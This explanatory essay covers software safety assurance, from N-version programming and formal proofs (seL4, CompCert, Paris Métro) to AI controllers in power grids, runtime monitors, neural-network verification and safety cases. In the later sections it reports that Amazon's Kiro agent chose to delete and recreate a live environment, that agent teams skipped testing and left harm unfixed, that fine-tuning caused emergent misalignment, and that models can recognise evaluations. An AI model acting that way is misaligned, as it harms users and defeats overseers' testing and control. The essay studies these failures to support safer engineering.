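The main critics were Algirdas Avižienis, who had promoted N-version programming, and several of his former students. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson quote them as writing that the experiment measured a "casual programming process" by "classroom programmers", on a small problem with too little testing. The critics' own group had written six versions of a flight-control program under stricter rules. Of the 82 faults the group removed before accepting the programs, only one pair was identical.

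Knight and Leveson answered that voting breaks down when programs fail on the same input, even if their faults are different. Many of the coincident failures in their experiment came from faults that seemed unrelated. They also found no sign that the critics had tested whether programs fail independently. A NASA team that included one of the critics later analysed 20 programs written under a process much like the stricter one, and it also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

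The critics were right that small student programs cannot show what professional teams would achieve, and Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the program they had studied. But the NASA result answers the complaint about method well, and it makes it a poor assumption, in any safety calculation, that separately written versions fail independently.

Programs can fail together even if their authors have nothing in common, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that 1 percent of inputs are hard, and that each program fails on a tenth of these and never on the rest. Each then fails on one input in 1,000. Two independent programs would fail together on one input in a million, but these two fail together on one in 10,000:

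```
0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001
```

Running different versions of a program is most useful where the system can safely stop if they disagree, which a rocket in flight cannot do. The Airbus A310 had two programs controlling its slats and flaps. If they disagreed by too much, the system disconnected and the crew used backup procedures. Railway signals around Gothenburg turned red if their two programs disagreed.

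Cost used to limit the method, since five versions cost about five times as much as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with many versions again because AI systems have made programs much cheaper to write. But the hard inputs are still hard when AI writes the programs. Versions written by one model, or by models trained on similar text, may also share more mistakes than the students' versions did.

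### What the seL4 team proved

A proof can cover infinitely many cases without trying them one by one. For example, the sum of any two even numbers is even because 2a + 2b = 2(a + b) for all integers a and b. Formal verification applies the same kind of reasoning to programs.

One of the most thorough examples is seL4, an operating system kernel. A defect in this core part can affect everything that runs on the computer. A team in Australia finished the main proof in 2009. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, gives these figures:

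| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Kernel code in the C language | 8,700 lines |
| Part of that code covered by the proof | 7,500 lines |
| Hand-written assembly code, not covered | 600 lines |
| Proof | 200,000 lines |
| Design, programming, documentation and proof | about 25 person-years |

The proof has about 27 lines for each line of code it verifies. The effort includes new research and tools, so a second project of this kind should take less work. But the team has to update the proof whenever the kernel changes. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) reports that by 2014 the team was maintaining 480,000 lines of proofs and specifications.

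The main property, functional correctness, means that the C code always behaves as the specification describes, which rules out whole classes of error, such as writing past the end of a list. The team later proved that the machine code matches the C code, so on supported processors nobody has to trust the compiler, the program that translates one into the other. The team also proved that a program running on a properly configured kernel cannot change another program's data without permission.

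The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the kernel's verified code in more than 15 years. This is the developers' own account, but the comparison with unverified code is persuasive, because over the same period they did find defects in unverified versions of the kernel, such as one for multicore processors, and in every kind of code that the proof assumes to be correct. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* warns that faults may remain in the assembly code, the start-up code and the handling of the processor's cache.

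The team therefore still runs hundreds of tests for every change. Some check the assumptions, and others check that the specification describes what the developers intended. June Andronick, one of the kernel's developers, stresses in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that building a system on a verified kernel does not make the system verified or free of bugs.

In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought proof might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but they believed no such problems existed yet. The verified part of seL4 is a strong candidate for one, but it is tiny compared with the software in a car or an aircraft.

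### Defects at the edges of a proof

Studies of other verified software have found a similar pattern. Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested C compilers in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011) by generating random programs and looking for wrong translations. They found errors in every compiler they tried, including early versions of CompCert, a compiler with a correctness proof. CompCert's errors were outside the verified part. After its developers corrected them, six processor-years of testing found no more wrong translations.

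In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified distributed systems, which are programs that run on several computers at once. They found 16 defects, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong results. Most occurred where verified code interacted with unverified code, for example in the routines that send data over a network. A few were in the specifications or the verification tools.

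These results are good evidence that proof works on the code it covers. They also suggest concentrating tests on what a proof assumes. But nobody knows how often a "proved" property of software turns out to be false in practice. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that the profession did not collect evidence on this.

### A wrong requirement on the Boeing 737 MAX

A proof checks a program against its specification, so it can't show that the specification itself is dangerous. The Boeing 737 MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which affected how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added a program called MCAS to compensate. If a sensor showed the wings meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

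In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from a single sensor on each of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft made the flight-control software MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

MCAS largely did what Boeing had specified. It used one of the aircraft's two angle sensors at a time, and it could act again after the pilots had corrected the angle of the nose. MCAS originally worked only at high speed, needed a second kind of measurement to confirm the danger and could move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees. Boeing later extended it to lower speeds, dropped the second measurement and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. As with Ariane 5, engineers carried over a judgement that was reasonable for one design to another.

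Boeing had rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major" rather than "catastrophic" because it assumed that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds. The NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator by moving the tail without simulating the sensor fault that could cause the movement. The test pilots therefore did not face the stall warning and the speed and altitude alerts that the fault also sets off.

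Engineers could probably have formally proved that MCAS met its specification. Trying to prove that no single faulty sensor could repeatedly push the nose down would have exposed the danger, because the proof would have failed at once. But an engineer who thought to write down that property would hardly have needed a proof to see that the design violated it.

One related part of the software, an alert meant to warn pilots when the two angle sensors disagreed, did violate its requirements. It did not work on most of the aircraft because Boeing's supplier had made it depend on an optional display. Verification could have caught that defect. To fix MCAS itself, Boeing had to change the requirements so that the program compares both sensors and acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep.

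### Driverless trains in Paris

Formal methods work well when engineers can specify safe behaviour exactly. Line 14 of the Paris Métro opened in 1998 without drivers. Matra Transport developed the line's safety-critical software with the B method. Engineers using this method start from a mathematical specification, turn it into code in small steps and prove that each step preserves the required properties.

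The result was about 86,000 lines of code, supported by nearly 28,000 proofs. The developers reported that later testing and the first period of passenger service revealed no defects in the proved software.

A metro line is well suited to proof. The track is closed to other traffic, platform doors keep people off it, and the engineers know every train's length and braking performance. A rule that two trains may never occupy the same section of track needs little interpretation. Proof still can't guarantee that the position sensors are accurate or that the brakes work, so engineers have to deal with those risks in other ways.

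### How AI has changed the cost of proof

AI systems are well suited to writing proofs because a simple program can check them. If a model writes an invalid proof, the checker rejects it and the model tries again, so nobody has to trust the model's reasoning.

AI systems quickly became better at proving programs correct. Chenyuan Yang and colleagues reported in *AutoVerus* (2024) that their system wrote correct proofs for more than 90 percent of 150 small existing programs, over half of them in less than 30 seconds. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025), Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues gave models a specification and asked them to write both the program and the proof. The models succeeded on 82 percent of tasks in Dafny, a language whose tools fill in much of the proof automatically, and on 27 percent in Lean, where the model has to write more of the proof itself.

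The models of late 2026 are much stronger and can write long machine-checked proofs in research mathematics, so these rates are now best read as a minimum. But the tasks were far smaller than an operating system kernel, and both tests supplied the specification, so the models did not have to decide what the programs should do.

Leaving that decision to a model is risky. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and a checker will accept the proof that it does. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Most programmers would notice that omission, but they might miss a similar one in the specification for a braking system.

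*VERINA* (Zhe Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested how well AI models write specifications, using 189 programming tasks described in ordinary language. The best model wrote a correct and complete specification for only about half of them. Newer models should do better, but a proof checker can't test whether a specification matches what people want.

Proofs are therefore becoming easier to write, and easier to repair when code changes. The effort of repairing them has kept most companies from attempting anything like seL4. Amazon's DNS code drifted away from a sound design partly because rechecking every small change takes effort, and an AI system could do much of that rechecking automatically.

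People who understand the physical system still have to read the specification and decide whether it is right. The main specification of seL4 is nearly 5,000 lines long, more than half the length of its C code, and it describes only a kernel. AI can draft a specification, look for contradictions and produce examples for people to judge. AI could also have pointed out that MCAS relied on one sensor, but Boeing already knew that and had misjudged how pilots would respond.

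Checking the assumptions about hardware and the outside world also takes as much work as before. An AI system might prove in an afternoon that a train's software always leaves enough room to stop, given a stated braking distance. Engineers would still have to run the train on wet rails to measure that distance.

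## What carries over to AI systems that control physical processes

Outside cars, most of the AI systems that grid operators and industrial regulators describe in their own documents advise people, meaning that a person has to act before anything physical changes. An AI system has direct control if its output moves a valve or switch, or changes a setting, without a person acting first.

### Advice and direct control

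ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes tools that improve the Texas grid operator's forecasts and give its staff recommendations when conditions change quickly. Choi's *Control Room of the Future* presents a US national laboratory's AI tool for helping operators with alarms. AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads* reports that another laboratory is working with Amazon in a trial control centre on tools that could suggest, for example, where to cut power during a wildfire.

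AI also helps with planning. The studies needed to connect a data centre to the grid can take months or years. Hendrik Hamann of Brookhaven National Laboratory said in POWER's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that his team's models could finish them in minutes.

The clearest examples of direct AI control are enclosed processes with a single owner. Google has let an AI system run the cooling in some of its data centres since 2018. Every five minutes the system reads thousands of sensors, predicts how possible new settings would affect energy use, and chooses the most efficient settings that stay within safety limits. The ordinary control system checks the new settings before applying them, and operators can take over at any time. In 2022 an AI system from Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of industrial controls, ran part of a chemical plant for 35 days.

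CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written jointly by nine security agencies from seven countries, recommends limiting AI control of physical equipment when no human is in the loop. The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial plants. Some controllers attached to machinery already run small predictive models, while companies mostly use large language models in their business systems.

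An advisory tool can end up controlling a system without anyone deciding that it should. If the tool is right 999 times in 1,000 and operators have seconds to respond, they will probably stop checking its suggestions. OATI's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, a software vendor's account of a panel that included California's grid operator, warns that one wrong recommendation can cascade into an outage. New York's audit of its utilities' AI use cited "growing dependency" as a risk, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. In *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026), an expert said that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. Those utilities would struggle to tell whether bad advice had caused an accident.

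### An outage at Amazon involving an AI agent

AI agents also change live computer systems. In December 2025, AWS's Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, went down in one region. The Financial Times reported, in an account summarised by Reuters, that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes, and that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The newspaper said the interruption lasted 13 hours.

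Amazon blamed user error in the form of misconfigured access controls, not AI. It said the outage affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customers had enquired about it. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system*, Amazon also told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, and that AI's involvement was a coincidence.

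Both accounts can be true. The permissions explain why the agent was able to delete the environment, but not why it chose such a drastic repair. A person with the same permissions could have done the same damage, but an engineer who knew that customers were using the system would presumably have tried something smaller first. Amazon now requires a second person to review access to live systems, which should help guard against bad decisions by both engineers and agents.

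### Old lessons in new systems

Identical copies of an AI controller can fail together, as Ariane 5's guidance units did. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes a simulation of a very cold week in Europe, in which AI systems that adjusted the heating in large buildings more than doubled the grid's energy reserves and cut average costs by about 10 percent. But if 100,000 buildings run the same model and each cuts its demand by 15 kilowatts at the same moment, the grid loses 1,500 megawatts of demand, about as much as in the 2024 Virginia incident.

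Operators also need to know when a monitor fails. If an AI tool that filters alarms stops working, operators see the same lack of alarms that misled FirstEnergy's staff in 2003. A heartbeat signal can show that the tool has stopped, but not that it is running and wrongly filtering out every alarm. Engineers could detect that second failure by sending a known test alarm at intervals and checking that it reaches the screen.

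Operators should introduce new models in stages and be able to revert to the previous system. CISA recommends starting on test equipment, moving to realistic systems with real hardware, and only then trying the model in live operation. Operators should also set thresholds at which a plant returns to ordinary automation. A company can restore an old version of a model in minutes, but that won't repair an overheated transformer. Returning to manual control also requires people who still know how to run the plant by hand, and CISA warns that relying on AI can erode those skills.

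Controllers that work well separately can still interact badly. RAND researchers ran thousands of simulations of a power grid and found that its overall performance began to decline as more of its operators used AI. The operators with AI chose from a wider range of actions, and those without it struggled to interpret and respond to the unexpected ones.

### Teams of agents that check less

Cooperating copies of the same model can also do worse than one copy working alone. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked AI agents to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had two goals, to catch at least 95 percent of cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. With 28 sepsis cases among 100 test patients, the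 agents could not meet both:

```
27 treated × $4,000 + 73 discharged × $500 = $144,500
average per patient                        = $1,445
```

They therefore had to choose between safety and cost. In some runs one agent wrote the whole program, and in others a manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents, all running the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's.

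Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, so they were less likely to discover that it missed patients. When they did, they were less likely to try to fix it and more likely to treat it as someone else's job. Across all five models, single agents scored about 24 points higher than teams. The difference fell to about 4 points once the researchers allowed for whether anyone had tested the program, found harm and attempted a repair. There was a similar gap in responsibility between FirstEnergy's computer staff and its operators in 2003.

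Group chats and reviews of one another's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a document stating the safety requirements for the whole system, and to make one agent responsible for making sure the finished program met them, with authority to change anyone's code.

The size of the gap is hard to predict. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview's teams did only 3 points worse than a single agent, while the other models' teams did 12 to 17 points worse. The researchers tested only Anthropic's models, on software and consulting tasks, so the exact figures are weak evidence about agents running a power station. But the result is a good reason to test a team of agents as a team, even if each agent has passed its own tests.

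### What learned components add

Engineers cannot fully specify many of the jobs people want to give AI. They can easily write down a voltage limit, but they can't list every unacceptable way to meet it. RAND warns that an AI system might divert energy from older, less efficient homes if doing so improved the grid's overall performance. Engineers could add a rule against this only if they thought of it beforehand.

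A learned component can also behave differently when its input changes slightly or becomes unfamiliar. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, include figures for a network trained specifically to withstand small changes to images. It classified 83.5 percent of test images correctly. A verification tool then looked for changes of less than 1 percent in the brightness of each pixel that would make the network wrong:

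| Result | Share of test images |
|---|---|
| Correct, and proved to stay correct | 66.0% |
| The tool ran out of time | 6.6% |
| Correct, but a tiny change makes it wrong | about 10.9% |
| Wrong from the start | 16.5% |

Ordinary camera noise would rarely produce these worst-case changes, but aging equipment or a changing process can shift a controller's input much further. CISA calls the resulting loss of accuracy "model drift". RAND is concerned about natural disasters and other emergencies, which the training data barely cover and which are when a grid most needs good decisions.

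Retraining an AI model can change behaviour that engineers did not mean to change. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to about 20 percent of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. When programmers change one routine in ordinary software, they can often work out which other routines depend on it and concentrate their tests there. Engineers can't trace the effects of retraining this way, so they need to repeat all the tests.

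Some models can also tell when someone is testing them. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed models a mix of test and real conversations. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for the human baseline and 50 percent for guessing. Today's models are more capable, so the 83 percent figure probably understates their ability.

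Volkswagen put software in about 11 million diesel cars that recognised official emissions tests and ran the full pollution controls only during them. Its engineers wrote that behaviour deliberately, but an AI model may learn to behave differently during tests without anyone intending it. The risk depends on the kind of controller. A small network that adjusts voltage receives only electrical measurements and has no evident way to form an idea of a test. An agent built on a language model can form one, and if it behaves better during tests, even millions of hours of successful testing may not indicate how it will behave in service.

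### A checker for grid voltage

Engineers can limit what a complex controller is able to do instead of trying to predict everything it might do. The computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed the simplex architecture for this purpose. It combines the complex controller with a simple backup controller that engineers understand well. A runtime monitor checks each proposed action and switches control to the backup if the action would break a safety limit.

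Imagine a learned controller that sets the voltage at the supply end of a power line. Customers at the other end need between 0.95 and 1.05 times the normal voltage. The voltage drops along the line in proportion to their demand, and falls by 0.06 when they draw 1,000 megawatts:

```
customers' voltage = setting - 0.06 × (demand / 1,000 MW)
```

The monitor uses this formula to check each proposal. The invented backup controller always chooses 1.05. With demand at 1,000 megawatts:

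| Learned controller's proposal | Predicted voltage | Monitor's decision | Actual voltage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.09 | 1.03 | Accept | 1.03 |
| 1.12 | 1.06 | Reject and use the backup's 1.05 | 0.99 |

The learned controller can be as complicated as its designers like, because they need to trust only the monitor, the backup controller and the switch between the two controllers. These parts may be simple enough to verify formally.

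But the monitor's formula assumes that customers stay connected. Suppose that it accepts the setting of 1.09, and that a brief fault then makes 500 megawatts of data centres switch to their own power. The drop along the line halves, and the voltage rises above the limit. If the high voltage makes another 250 megawatts disconnect, it rises again:

```
before the fault:       1.09 - 0.060 = 1.030
500 MW disconnected:    1.09 - 0.030 = 1.060
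750 MW disconnected:    1.09 - 0.015 = 1.075
```

At its next check, the monitor will detect the high voltage and switch to the backup, which will lower the voltage to 1.035. By then, the second group of customers will already have disconnected. A proof that the monitor's code applies the formula correctly would still be valid, because the mistake is in the formula's assumption about demand.

A better monitor would accept a setting only if the voltage stayed within limits both before and after such a loss:

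```
everyone connected:     setting - 0.06 ≥ 0.95, so setting ≥ 1.01
500 MW disconnected:    setting - 0.03 ≤ 1.05, so setting ≤ 1.08
```

This monitor rejects 1.09. The protection limits the learned controller to settings from 1.01 to 1.08, whereas the first monitor allowed up to 1.11. On a longer line, where full demand lowers the voltage by 0.12, the setting would have to be at least 1.07. If all the demand could disappear at once, the setting also could not exceed 1.05. No fixed setting meets both conditions, so the grid would need equipment that adjusts voltage faster.

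Someone still has to know that 500 megawatts could disconnect. Virginia's utility did not know its data centres' settings in 2024, so it would have had trouble choosing that number. The monitor also needs its own measurements, because a broken sensor shared with the learned controller could give both wrong readings. It also has to hand over control early enough for the backup to restore safe operation. A backup that needs ten seconds to lower the voltage is little use if customers disconnect after one second.

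### What tools can prove about a neural network

Engineers can also try to verify the learned component itself. They give a verification tool the network, a range of inputs and a property the output should have. The tool tries either to prove that the property holds for every input in the range or to find an input for which the property fails.

A simple way to do this is to calculate the limits of each value inside the network. For example, a network might compute a − b, where a and b both equal the input x, and x lies between 0 and 1. The output is always 0. But if the tool treats a and b separately, using only the fact that each lies between 0 and 1, it calculates that the output could be anywhere from −1 to 1. If it divides the range of x into ten equal pieces, a and b can differ by at most 0.1 within each piece, so it can prove that the output always lies between −0.1 and 0.1.

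Dividing the range takes much more computation as inputs are added. Splitting the range of each of five inputs into ten pieces gives 100,000 combinations, and a small colour image has 3,072 inputs. The best tools therefore track how values depend on one another and use more efficient ways to divide the problem.

Ladner and colleagues compared 13 tools on 3,373 problems in the main part of the 2026 competition. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them (94 percent), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. A tool that researchers had built in two months using an AI coding agent came second, settling 3,108.

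In some of these problems, a network proposed how to run a power grid, and the tools had to check whether small changes in customers' demand could make its proposals break limits on voltage, power lines or generators by more than a set tolerance. These networks had 4,000 to 680,000 parameters, the values that training adjusts. Other problems involved controllers for simple machines and a network for avoiding aircraft collisions, which had five inputs and 13,000 parameters. Verification is therefore becoming practical for small networks that read a few sensors.

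The largest network in the competition, an image classifier, had 138 million parameters, and the largest language models have thousands of times as many. Properties such as "never take an action that endangers the plant" are also much harder to state than a limit on voltage. The 94 percent figure comes from problems that researchers chose partly to compare tools, so it is not a success rate for networks in service.

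Some of the tools also gave wrong answers. The fourth-place tool had 94 results that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a required counterexample, while the winner had one. Many tools reason about exact numbers, but computers round them, so a result very close to a limit can depend on the machine. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

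A proof may be correct but apply only to a simplified model of the physical system. In one problem, verification tools had to check that a neural network controller would keep a small drone stable. A second neural network, trained to approximate the drone's motion, replaced the real drone, so the proof covers the real drone only as far as that approximation is accurate.

### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

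Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want developers of sufficiently dangerous AI systems to show with numbers that their systems are safe. Their proposal has three parts, each of which has a counterpart in the voltage example:

| Part | What it does | In the voltage example |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings | The formula for the customers' voltage |
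| Safety specification | Defines which effects are acceptable | Voltage between 0.95 and 1.05 |
| Verifier | Produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of harm, that others can check | The calculation that settings from 1.01 to 1.08 are safe |

Some researchers argue that testing alone is not enough to ensure that AI systems are safe. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. The researchers compare AI to bridges. In the 1870s, about a quarter of bridges collapsed within a decade, and better theory helped bring that rate below 0.4 percent per decade.

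Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, made five objections:

- Proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars, but it covered only defects in the code. By one estimate, software accounts for about 20 percent of the risk on Mars missions, which have failed about half the time. Perfect software would therefore lower the failure rate only from about 50 percent to 40.
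- The most serious threats are too complicated to model. To prove that a new virus is harmless, for example, researchers would need to simulate its effects on a human body. In 2022 they could simulate one very simple cell for 20 minutes.
- Even with a perfect model, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough. A map of one millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes.
- AI can help with proofs, but it may not solve the problems of modelling and measurement until it is already dangerously powerful.
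- A proof describes a design, and an inspector cannot easily confirm that the machine in the room matches it.

One reader replied that Dickson had attacked a more ambitious proposal than the real one, since proving that a DNA-making machine will not make any pathogen on a list of known ones doesn't require simulating a human body. Steve Omohundro, whose work Dickson had also criticised, answered in the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that engineers should design systems to be easy to verify. He also said that physicists already have complete laws for everyday conditions and that AI would soon make proofs easy to produce.

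Other readers doubted that this would be enough. One pointed out that a programmer can prove what a program does, but not that it will never harm another system, since an innocent-looking series of requests might trigger an unknown defect in a database elsewhere. Another argued that engineers rely on measurements and safety margins because they can't derive the behaviour of real materials from fundamental physics.

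Omohundro was right about proofs, since AI systems now write long ones that computers can check. But this does not answer Dickson's objection that modelling is the harder part, because Dickson had already accepted that AI would help with proofs. Dickson was wrong, though, to treat the proposal as a demand for certainty, because Dalrymple and colleagues also accept an upper limit on the probability of harm. Where the model is uncertain, they recommend assuming the worst, as the improved voltage monitor does.

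The proposal is most convincing for enclosed processes with a few measurable limits, such as a cooling plant or a metro line. A regional grid is harder because its behaviour depends on equipment owned by many companies, which don't fully describe it to one another. Nobody has a world model that is close to adequate for an agent that can write code, send messages and persuade people.

The dispute also affects what the law should demand. Max Tegmark argued in the talk *Provably Safe AI* that it should be illegal to build artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds, just as companies may not sell drugs without them. The comparison supports a weaker requirement than proof, though, because drug regulators rely mainly on trials. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* supports using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for making AI itself safe.

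### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It can combine proofs, tests and engineering judgement, and it should make clear which claims depend on which evidence. For the voltage controller, part of it might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor rejects unsafe settings | Formal proof of its code | A wrong formula |
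| The formula matches the real line | Measurements at different levels of demand | New customers or equipment |
| No more than 500 MW disconnects at once | The data centres' settings and past events | Owners who change their settings |
| The backup works when needed | Regular trials on the live system | Trials only in mild conditions |

The last column is the most useful because it shows when the operator should revisit the argument. Ariane 5's engineers had no such prompt to reconsider their unprotected conversion.

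A safety case can also give false confidence. The British military aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. The official review found that its safety case had become a paperwork exercise because the people preparing it assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. A reviewer who tries to disprove the safety argument is therefore more useful than one who checks that it is complete.

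AI developers have begun to adapt the safety-case method. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for the most advanced AI, cites a template for arguing that a model is incapable of serious cyberattacks. That kind of argument helps little with a physical controller, which has to be able to move valves and switches to do its job. Its developers have to argue that it won't misuse that ability or that something else will stop it if it tries to.

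### Rules for factories, aircraft and cars

The rules differ mainly in whether anyone has to approve the AI before it goes into service:

| Field | Approval before use | AI-specific rules and guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial control | Depends on the industry and country | Mostly voluntary, including CISA's principles |
| Aircraft | Required | US and European regulators are developing methods for learned software |
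| Cars in the United States | No federal approval; some states require permits | Voluntary standards, with recalls if a defect appears |
| Fully automated cars in the EU | Required | Regulators examine the design and the maker's safety management |

In industrial control, the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommends against using AI to correct faults in safety functions above the lowest of the standard's four safety levels. CISA notes that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards of industrial plants, and that most international AI standards were written with office computing in mind. The EU's AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in the supply of electricity, gas or water. The Act's duties for high-risk AI had not taken effect by early December 2026.

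Aviation regulators are addressing AI in stages. In its 2024 plan for AI safety, the FAA separates software that stops learning before it enters service from software that keeps learning in flight. Engineers can test the first kind as a fixed product, although they can't read the rules it has learned. The FAA's European counterpart, EASA, is starting with AI that assists pilots or works alongside them, leaving more independent systems for later. This approach delays any benefits but gives regulators time to learn from failures that a pilot can still correct.

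Carmakers have more freedom in the United States, where they certify their own vehicles and regulators usually step in after a problem appears, as they did with Waymo. UL 4600, a voluntary standard, calls for makers of driverless vehicles to produce a safety case. ISO published guidance on AI in road vehicles in 2024. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of the same year sets the goal that driverless cars be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

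Older rules can cover AI even if they never mention it. NERC's requirement to monitor the alarm processor still applies if that processor is a neural network. But the rule does not require the monitor to detect when an AI system that is still running misidentifies which alarms matter.
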